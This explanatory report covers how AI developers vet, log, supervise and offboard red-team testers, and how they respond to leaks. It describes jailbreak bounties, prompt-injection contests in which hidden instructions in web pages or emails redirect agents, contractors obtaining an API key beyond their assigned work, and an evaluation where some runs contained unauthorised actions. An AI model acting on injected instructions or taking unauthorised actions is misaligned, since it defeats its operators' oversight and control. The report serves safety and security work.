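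### Telling testing from misuse

The developer should log every prompt and answer, with the login, the time and the model version. It also has to check that logging works when the safeguards are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case in which part of the logging failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block biological weapons questions didn't run on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors rate and talk to its models. A flag meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges for review. The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could search them later. A developer can catch this kind of fault by sending a prompt that should raise an alert and confirming that the alert arrives.

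Anthropic then used one of its models to search everything people had typed during those eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the 30 came from the flagged 378, staff had about an 8% chance of reading any given malicious transcript among them. Setting authorised work aside made the search manageable, but a dishonest red teamer's transcripts would have been among those set aside, most of which staff didn't read.

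A red teamer's authorised questions look like misuse, so the reviewer has to compare the logs with the agreed task. The virologist's written assignment might cover three viruses and the steps from obtaining a sample to growing it. Questions about a fourth virus would stand out, as would a login from an unexpected country or detailed troubleshooting of a culture that nobody asked the virologist to grow. Comparing the logs with the virologist's report also helps. If the model gave an alarming answer and the report omits it, the reviewer should ask why. The reviewer needs to know enough biology to notice these problems, and needs vetting too, because they read the same answers.

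Honest testers also stray from the plan, often because they have found something interesting. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods, so a reviewer may have no list of steps to compare with the logs. The assignment can specify which topics, targets and tools are off limits, and testers can write a one-line note before departing from the plan. The reviewer should respond to a first mismatch by asking the tester about it, because a developer that suspends people for curiosity will end up with testers who explore only the obvious questions.

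Logs that nobody reads are useful only after something has gone wrong. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests finished. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office notes that the earliest of the incidents happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. A human tester's misuse could have gone unnoticed for as long.

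Even by reviewing prompts, the developer won't catch a virologist who keeps to the assignment and remembers the answers. The developer can divide the work so that no tester sees every step of a dangerous procedure, but then none of them can judge whether the steps fit together.

### Keeping an evaluator's methods private

Independent evaluators object that a developer who reads every log also learns how they test. The developer would see the questions and could work out what counts as a failure. If the questions got into training data, even by accident, the next model's score would mean less. The developer could also start preparing a rebuttal before the evaluator had finished.

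OpenAI has given some assessors what it calls "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. This protects the assessors' methods, but it leaves little to investigate after a leak. It also hides misuse that shows only across many requests, such as slow distillation.

Less drastic arrangements are possible. The developer's security staff could hold the logs under a contract that forbids training on them and keeps them from the people who build the model. An automated monitor could compare the evaluator's questions with the agreed scope and pass on only its alerts. The evaluator could also keep the logs and open them to the developer after a specified event, such as a suspected leak, but it would then hold any evidence against itself. An outside custodian would avoid that problem but cost more.

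Evaluators need their own copies of some transcripts to defend their findings. Hurel and colleagues propose forbidding evaluators from logging data in a way that could support distillation. The contract should therefore state how many answers an evaluator may keep and for how long.

Zero retention is reasonable when an established organisation with its own monitoring tests a model whose safeguards are on. If the same organisation tests a model that never refuses, a custodian is better. The developer should keep full logs of the virologist's work, because an individual has no monitoring of their own and a leaked answer could do far more harm than a leaked method.

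### Hazardous answers and confidentiality

A virologist testing a model should know in advance what to do if it produces a workable way to make a virus more dangerous. They should mark the answer, leave it in the workspace, and phone a named contact instead of emailing the text. Their report can then cite the log entry without repeating the answer. These rules mainly prevent careless exposure, but they also stop the virologist from asking a trusted colleague whether the answer is right, so the developer should provide a second approved expert to check it.

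Hurel and colleagues recommend setting a deadline in hours for reporting such discoveries and legally protecting good-faith research. Without that protection, testers might not report a dangerous answer for fear of being blamed for producing it.

Non-disclosure agreements support these rules. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published make all outputs of unreleased models confidential, including work the assessor created with them, and require the assessor to have procedures to prevent unauthorised disclosure. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each developer, then wrote the public version after the developers had approved which non-public information it could disclose. Such agreements slow publication and can keep a danger secret from people who need to know about it. The contract should therefore name a government body that the tester may warn if the developer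 doesn't act.

### Subcontractors and their staff

About 50,000 people had access to the platforms where Anthropic's biological filters were off, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged in its report on the lapse that many of the vendors could not have screened out someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon. It added that such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red teamer.

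A few contractors on the same platforms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web doesn't connect this with the leak that Bloomberg reported in April, but the two accounts are similar. The flaw stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes after an outsider reported it. Developers should make it easy for outsiders to send such reports, since Anthropic learned of the problem this way.

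The contract can require the consultancy to name everyone who will log in or read transcripts, including freelancers and system administrators, and to ask permission before it subcontracts. Any subcontractor should run the same checks. The developer should issue the logins itself, so that the consultancy can't give the virologist's place to someone else. The consultancy should tell the developer the same day someone leaves. The developer should also assess the consultancy's security before the test starts, as Hurel and colleagues recommend.

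If every client inspected a small consultancy, the inspections could take longer than the testing, so developers should accept a recent audit that another client commissioned. When a vendor has thousands of workers, a developer can't vet them all as closely as it vets a virologist. The developer can give most of them only models with the safeguards on, and reserve versions without safeguards for a small group whose names it knows.

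### The last day

The virologist's login should stop working at the end of the six weeks unless someone renews it. Otherwise, the developer depends on a busy manager to remember to close it, and a thief could use a forgotten account unnoticed. Expiry can also interrupt a test the day before the virologist confirms a finding, but a warning a week ahead and a short, recorded extension would solve this. If the virologist leaves the consultancy early, access should end that day.

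An exit checklist covers what expiry misses:

- Cancel API keys and open sessions, and remove the tester from shared folders and chat channels.
- Collect the hardware key and any borrowed computer.
- Ask for findings the tester hasn't yet reported, and decide who will follow them up.
- Get written confirmation that the tester and the consultancy have deleted their transcripts.
- Tell the tester which duties continue, and whom to call if someone asks about the work.
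- Pay what is owed, and ask whether the tester has any complaints.

Somebody should then try the tester's old login to confirm that it fails. The developer can't verify deletion on a private laptop, which is another reason to use a managed workspace. Deletion may also leave an evaluator unable to defend published results, so the developer or a custodian should keep the underlying records for an agreed period.

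### After a suspected leak

If part of a test transcript appears on a public forum in the fourth week, the developer should suspend the virologist's access at once, including open sessions, and explain that this is a precaution and that pay will continue. Speed matters more than certainty at this stage. When AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026, the institute ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre later that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

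The developer should next preserve the evidence by halting any automatic deletion of logs, copying the workspace before anyone tidies it, and asking the consultancy not to wipe the virologist's computer. Someone who had no part in the test should hold the copies.

To work out what was leaked and who could have leaked it, investigators can match the leaked text to a session in the logs and list everyone who could see that session. Besides the virologist, the list might include the reviewer, a second expert and the consultancy's administrators. Until investigators can use the logs to rule material out, the developer should assume that the leaker took everything the login could access. Investigators should also check sessions other than the one that prompted the investigation. AISI checked all 122 runs of its evaluation, using automated scanning and expert reading, and found unauthorised actions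 in ten.

Depending on what the investigators find, the developer can cancel an exposed key, close an open folder, or block a leaked jailbreak and test it on its other models. It can ask the forum to remove a hazardous answer but can't recall the copies that people have already made.

The developer should notify the consultancy, other developers whose models may have the same weakness, and anyone the leak has harmed. If the answer could help someone build a weapon, the developer should also tell the government. Having the contacts ready saves time. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and began notifying Irregular and the affected organisations on the Monday, but by Thursday it had still not reached one of those organisations.

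Before making a permanent decision, the developer should tell the virologist what the evidence is and give them a chance to explain it. If the logs point to the reviewer's account instead, the developer should restore the virologist's access and tell the consultancy that the virologist was not responsible.

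## How strict vetting changes who tests and what they find

Each check a developer adds turns some applicants away and discourages others from applying. This leaves fewer people who might leak information, but also fewer who might find the model's flaws.

### A model of pool size

Suppose a developer admits *n* testers, and each has the same chance *p* of leaking something serious. If one tester's behaviour has no bearing on another's, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Likewise, if each tester has a chance *q* of finding a given flaw, the chance that somebody finds it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Invented values for *p* and *q* give these results:

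| Testers | At least one leak, *p* = 0.1% | At least one leak, *p* = 0.2% | Somebody finds the flaw, *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 200 | 18% | 33% | 87% |
| 500 | 39% | 63% | 99% |

With 20 testers, the developer is fairly safe from leaks but will probably miss the flaw. With 500, it will almost certainly find the flaw, but the chance of a leak is about 40%, or above 50% if looser vetting raises *p* to 0.2%. Extra testers become less useful as the pool grows. At *p* = 0.1%, going from 20 testers to 100 adds 45 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw and less than 8 to the chance of a leak. Going from 200 to 500 adds only 13 points to the first but 21 to the second.

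The best number of testers depends on how bad a leak would be compared with missing the flaw. At *p* = 0.1%, it is about 250 if the two would do equal harm and about 180 if a leak would do twice as much. If a leak would do ten times as much harm, the first tester only breaks even and each additional one makes things worse. Missing a flaw in a model that is about to launch may well be worse than an early leak of a jailbreak for it, but a leak of the weights could easily be more than ten times as bad as missing one flaw.

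A small group of skilled testers can find a flaw as reliably as a much larger group of less skilled ones. Twenty testers who each have a 10% chance of finding the flaw will find it 88% of the time, about as often as 210 testers with a 1% chance each. At the same probability *p* of a leak per tester, the smaller group has a 2% chance of a leak and the larger one 19%. A check that removed less skilled testers and kept the skilled ones would therefore barely lower the chance of finding the flaw, but a background check doesn't measure skill.

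### Why testers are not independent

Both formulas assume testers are independent, which they aren't. Suppose only Tamil speakers can notice a certain flaw, they make up 5% of willing testers, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it. The average chance is still 1%, and an open call that brought in 500 people, about 25 of them Tamil speakers, would almost certainly find the flaw. A panel of 20 people from English-speaking universities might include no Tamil speakers, and would miss the flaw however long it worked. A panel of 20 with four Tamil speakers would find it 59% of the time, about three times as often as the formula predicts for a group that size.

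Vetting tends to make testers more alike. A developer that asks testers for a recognised employer, several years' residence in one country and referees it has heard of will get people who trained in similar places and try similar attacks. Ahmad and colleagues recommend varying a group's profession, education, age, location and languages to suit the model. OpenAI prioritised scientific and cybersecurity expertise for GPT-4, and experience with bias and misinformation for the image generator DALL-E 3.

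Leaks aren't independent either. The artists who leaked Sora acted together over a shared grievance, and one breach at a staffing firm can expose hundreds of logins. When leaks cluster, a programme is more likely to have none than the formula predicts, but it may have several at once. The value of *p* can also change with the size of the pool, because an open call attracts people who mainly want access to the model, and the developer can't supervise 500 testers as closely as 20. Nobody has measured how far a background check lowers *p* for AI testers.

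### Anthropic's invited and public tests

Anthropic has tested its constitutional classifiers with both an invited group and the public. These programs read a user's prompts and a model's answers and block harmful exchanges. Anthropic trains them on examples that an AI generates from written rules about what to allow.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the invited test, a bounty run through HackerOne. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Applicants described their experience and answered open-ended questions, and a Claude model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. This was a light check, since an articulate person with bad intentions could write a good answer about ethics. The group included professors, contractors who jailbreak models for a living and motivated newcomers.

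Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article about the same research, describes the public challenge, in which anyone could attack an updated version of the system for a week in February 2025.

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Hours per person | 26 | 11 |
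| Task | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader that participants could use as they worked |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Answered every question | Nobody | Four entrants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

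The open challenge seems to have done better with fewer hours, but its participants attacked a different system. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, while the updated design added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals. The automatic grader also helped the public participants by quickly showing them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out.

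Chance could also explain the result. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of about 0.3% per person. At that rate, 183 people attacking the same system would find none 58% of the time. Calculated by hours instead, a group that spent 4,720 hours would find none 28% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show that an open pool finds more than an invited one. The participant count is also uncertain, because Anthropic's chart gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, and others may have tried and failed.

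Later bounty rounds produced better evidence that a group of testers can miss something important. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found four jailbreaks that got an older design to answer every question, after an average of 27 hours' work. They sent 569,000 queries to a newer, two-stage design and found none. Expert red teamers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. These experts evidently had skills or tools that the bounty participants lacked.

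### Open contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the largest open contests. In the spring of 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in simulated jobs, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every one of the 22 models failed at every type of task. Several of the models were unreleased, which shows that open contests can test models before launch. Participants didn't see the models' real names, so a leak would have revealed less about any particular model.

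A later contest tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan had held six rounds of this contest by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Reflection AI model. A round with $300,000 in prizes followed in October. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run 19 contests of all kinds, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

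Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the prompt injection contest, but many repeated the same idea, since participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several tasks and models with only small changes. Four of them each came from a single person. The most versatile worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that picked 20 of the 464 participants at random would have had about a 4% chance of including the person behind that template.

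A developer choosing testers from their applications might not have recognised the best ones. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were now able and willing to attack frontier models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The platform's community of about 15,000 had not shrunk, but he said it had taken a lot of work to keep people engaged. Fredrikson has a business interest in attracting participants, though his claim that fewer people can do this work fits the small number of people behind the best attacks.

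These contests show that open pools find many weaknesses. None gave the same models to a vetted panel, so they don't show how many of those weaknesses a vetted panel would have missed.

### Hack the Pentagon

The US Defense Department tried something between the two in 2016, when it invited hackers to attack five of its public websites. Participants in the Hack the Pentagon programme needed a US taxpayer number and the right to work in the country. Anyone who wanted a reward also had to accept a basic criminal background check. More than 1,400 people registered, over 250 sent in at least one report, and 138 reports described real flaws that nobody else had reported.

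These rules still left the department with a large and productive pool of testers, but the websites were already public, so a dishonest participant gained little by joining. People who refused the background check could still report a flaw if they gave up the reward. AI developers could offer the same option for guarded models, but not for a helpful-only model, because a dishonest tester would want the access itself. The department didn't run an unscreened contest alongside this one, so we don't know how many flaws the excluded foreigners would have found.

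### The missing figures on refusals

No AI developer appears to publish how many testers it refuses or how many withdraw when asked for a passport. The closest data come from Anthropic's bounty, which turned away about half of its applicants, but it selected for skill and ethics together, and the published scores cover only the people it invited. More than half of those invited never became active, for reasons Sharma and colleagues don't give. Ordinary attrition on that scale could easily hide the effect of a passport check. The biosecurity figures are also incomplete, because they count refusals but not scientists who left the field.

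A developer could collect the missing figures with little effort by recording how many people start an application, stop at each step, fail a check or win an appeal. It could also invite the people it rejected to attack a released model in an open contest. If they found flaws that the approved testers had missed, the developer would have some evidence of what its vetting causes it to miss.

### Who gets left out

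Some of the best-known jailbreakers work under pseudonyms. Sharma and colleagues credit one of them, known online as Pliny, with the "God-Mode" attack, which they cite as an example of a universal jailbreak. People hide their names because they fear harassment or legal trouble, or because they don't want an employer to know about the hobby. A few have something worse to hide, and a developer that never learns their names can't tell which ones.

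Asking applicants for an institutional affiliation puts independent testers at a disadvantage. Gray Swan's Melbourne lawyer had no obvious professional reason to be good at jailbreaking, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become competent fairly quickly. People like this have contest results rather than a career in the field, and a form modelled on academic appointments has nowhere to list those results. OpenAI asks applicants to its biological bounties for both an affiliation and experience.

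Restrictions on foreign nationals also exclude the languages and local knowledge those testers would bring. A panel of Americans may not notice that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language. Partnerships with regional experts, such as the alliance at Microsoft that Siva Kumar describes, can replace some of this knowledge if the partners can get their own people approved.

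Old convictions are a particular problem in cybersecurity, where some skilled people learned by breaking the law. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, and two years later pleaded guilty in the United States to creating malware when he was younger. A rule against hacking convictions would exclude him from testing. The rule has some justification, because a developer can't easily distinguish someone who has changed from someone who only claims to have. Reviewing each conviction individually would let him make his case.

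Developers may also exclude critics. A company can call someone who complains in public unreliable, and confidential vetting makes the real reason for rejecting them hard to discover. Evaluators depend on companies that give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Chan was speaking about evaluators in general and gave no example of a company failing someone's background check as punishment. A developer can also exclude a critic without failing their background check, by no longer inviting them to test.

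### The case for strict vetting

A developer that turns away a good tester can often correct the mistake. Someone else may find the flaw, or the developer can run an open contest after launch and fix the flaws that entrants find. But if it admits a malicious tester, it can't recall copied weights or take back three months of answers given to a malicious biologist. It therefore makes sense to accept many more wrongful rejections than wrongful admissions.

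Strict vetting may also prevent few discoveries where vetting matters most. Hundreds of people with odd ideas can help find unexpected jailbreaks, but they can do that on a model with its safeguards on. A helpful-only model answers everybody, so testing it takes only a few specialists to judge how dangerous the answers are, and the developer can vet such a small group thoroughly. The contest results also suggest that a small number of very skilled people do most of the important work.

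Large pools can also attract people who want access for purposes other than red teaming. Cunningham and colleagues excluded some users' queries from their calculations because those users might have been using the bounty for something else. They don't describe what these users did, and it may have been as harmless as getting free homework help. They also replaced participants' credits for Anthropic's models with access to one particular model, partly to prevent misuse. If people will join a bounty for free use of a model with safeguards, some would surely join a larger programme to get one without them.

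This is a good argument for strictness with weights and the most dangerous unmitigated models. It is less convincing for guarded models, because missing a flaw can be irreversible too. If an attacker finds a universal jailbreak before the developer does, they may learn the same dangerous things a dishonest tester would have. Strict vetting also does little good if the check barely lowers *p*. In that case, a developer that shrinks its pool from 500 to 20 will lose discoveries, and most of the reduction in leaks will come from having fewer testers rather than more honest ones. In the model, the smaller pool cuts the chance of a leak from 39% to 2% even if the remaining testers are no more honest on average.

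### Different pools for different models

Most developers can use different pools of testers for different work. Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan's public contests use models with their safeguards on. Its private contests for AI companies sometimes use models without safeguards, and those participants pass vetting and sign non-disclosure agreements. Strong performers in public contests can get invitations to private work, so a newcomer without a famous employer can build a record for reviewers to inspect.

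A good contest record shows skill and gives some evidence of good conduct. Gray Swan requires a person to supervise each AI agent in its contests and bars anyone who ignores an agent's misbehavior. However, a patient spy can follow the rules for a year, so promotion to the private pool still requires an identity check and any other checks the model warrants.

Tiers work only if the developer puts each test in the right one. Officials worried about blame will tend to move every test into the strict tier, until an illustrator needs the same approval as a virologist. A developer can resist this by requiring a written reason for using the strict tier, such as that the model lacks safeguards or the tester will have access to its weights.

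Open contests on released models need the least vetting, because participants get little that an ordinary customer doesn't. But because these contests start after release, attackers can use a flaw before participants find it. Contests on unreleased models under false names avoid much of that delay, though skilled participants may recognise a model from its style.

Participants in an open contest can also publish the attacks they find. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. Dziemian and colleagues limited what the organisers spread by sending each developer only the attacks on its own models and giving the full set to the British and American government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all on an openly available model, and none of these worked on a closed model. These limits don't stop participants from posting attacks, so prizes should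 depend on keeping attacks private until the developer has had time to respond.

### One check for several developers

A neutral body, like the outside custodian suggested earlier for biologists, could check any tester once and tell every participating developer which tier the person qualifies for and when the approval expires. Each developer would still ask about conflicts of interest, because a tester's shares in one company matter differently to that company than to its rival.

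The body could also withhold pseudonymous testers' real names from developers. A developer would know only that the body had approved the person behind a pseudonym, and could ask for the name if a leak were traced to that account. This would bring back some jailbreakers who don't trust an AI company with their identity. It wouldn't work for tests where the law requires the developer to know a tester's nationality, unless the body could confirm nationality without revealing the name.

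Critics would gain some protection too. A developer could still decline to invite someone the body had approved, but it could no longer blame the background check. The body could go further and choose some of the testers for each model itself. Companies would probably resist giving secrets to people they hadn't selected.

If developers shared vetting checks, a wrongly rejected person would lose work with all of them at once. The body running the checks would need funding from outside the companies whose critics it protects. A pilot could start with identity and reference checks, which are the easiest to share, and leave decisions about the most dangerous models to each developer.

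Small approved pools may also be unfair. Ahmad and colleagues note that testers get early access to models, which may give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business. If the same 20 people test every release, they get this advantage every time. Reserving some places for newcomers would spread the advantage more widely and bring in new methods.

### Appeals and legal protection

An appeal can correct a mistaken rejection if the applicant learns the reason and a different person looks at the case.

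The appeals process has to be quick, since winning an appeal a month after launch is too late to help with that model. A developer could promise a decision within five working days and let the applicant test a guarded version in the meantime. Its rules should state that public criticism is not a ground for refusal, and someone outside the communications and product teams should handle appeals. Publishing the number of refusals, appeals and reversals each year would let outsiders notice if appeals never succeed. All four appeals in the American pathogen system in 2024 failed, which could mean that the original decisions were sound or that reviewers rarely change their minds.

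Appeals also have drawbacks. In the few cases where a full explanation would help a spy, the developer may have to give only a general reason. Writing reasons takes staff time, though much less than rerunning a test that missed a flaw.

People outside the approved pool also find flaws, but they may fear being sued or losing their accounts if they report them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do good-faith safety research and follow disclosure rules. It also suggests that independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies for protected access, so that companies don't just favour researchers they like. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still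 sue them or close their accounts.

The Defense Department's experience suggests that such promises can bring in many reports. After Hack the Pentagon, the department opened a permanent channel for anyone who found a flaw in its public systems and followed its rules. The channel had received 50,000 reports by March 2024. That figure is for reports rather than confirmed flaws, and the department would have received some of them anyway.

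For AI, the protection needs limits. Someone who extracts instructions for a weapon should report them privately, and should lose the protection if they publish them. A criminal may also claim to be a researcher after being caught, so the developer should check whether the person reported the flaw promptly and kept only as much of the answer as the report needed.

### Automated testers

Software can run thousands of attacks without adding anyone to the pool of testers. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against one another. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company built it because existing ways of red teaming didn't scale. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI used it to strengthen GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and kept it in-house because it works too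 well to release.

The people who run an automated attacker might still leak it because of debts or to share it with friends on Discord. A stolen copy could help criminals find jailbreaks, so the developer has to vet the operators as closely as it would vet human testers with the same abilities. Automation leaves fewer people to vet, but gives each of them a more powerful tool.

An automated attacker may also miss the same weaknesses its makers miss. Cunningham and colleagues advise regular human red teaming alongside synthetic tests, because a developer that relies on synthetic tests alone may tune its defences to a limited set of examples. The experts who beat their two-stage system also used automated tools. It makes sense for software to repeat and vary known attacks, and for the available human testers to look for new ones and judge how dangerous the model's answers are.

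### When testers get only days

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. When testers have only days, a two-week check excludes every new applicant, however suitable. Developers can avoid this by approving people before a model is ready and repeating only the quick parts, such as questions about new conflicts of interest, for each assignment. Newcomers still awaiting approval can start on a version with safeguards in place.

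Short tests also reduce the benefit of a large pool. In Anthropic's public challenge, four entrants answered all eight questions, and each finished on the sixth or seventh day. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it would have found no universal jailbreak. One jailbreak that Cunningham and colleagues describe took about 100 hours to develop, more than most people could work in a week.

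Testers also told Axios that they often had to share one connection to the model, with a usage limit. Under that limit, adding testers mostly divides the same number of questions among more people. Each added person would still raise the chance of a leak but might hardly change the chance of finding a flaw. The developer should therefore raise the limit or extend the test before admitting more people.
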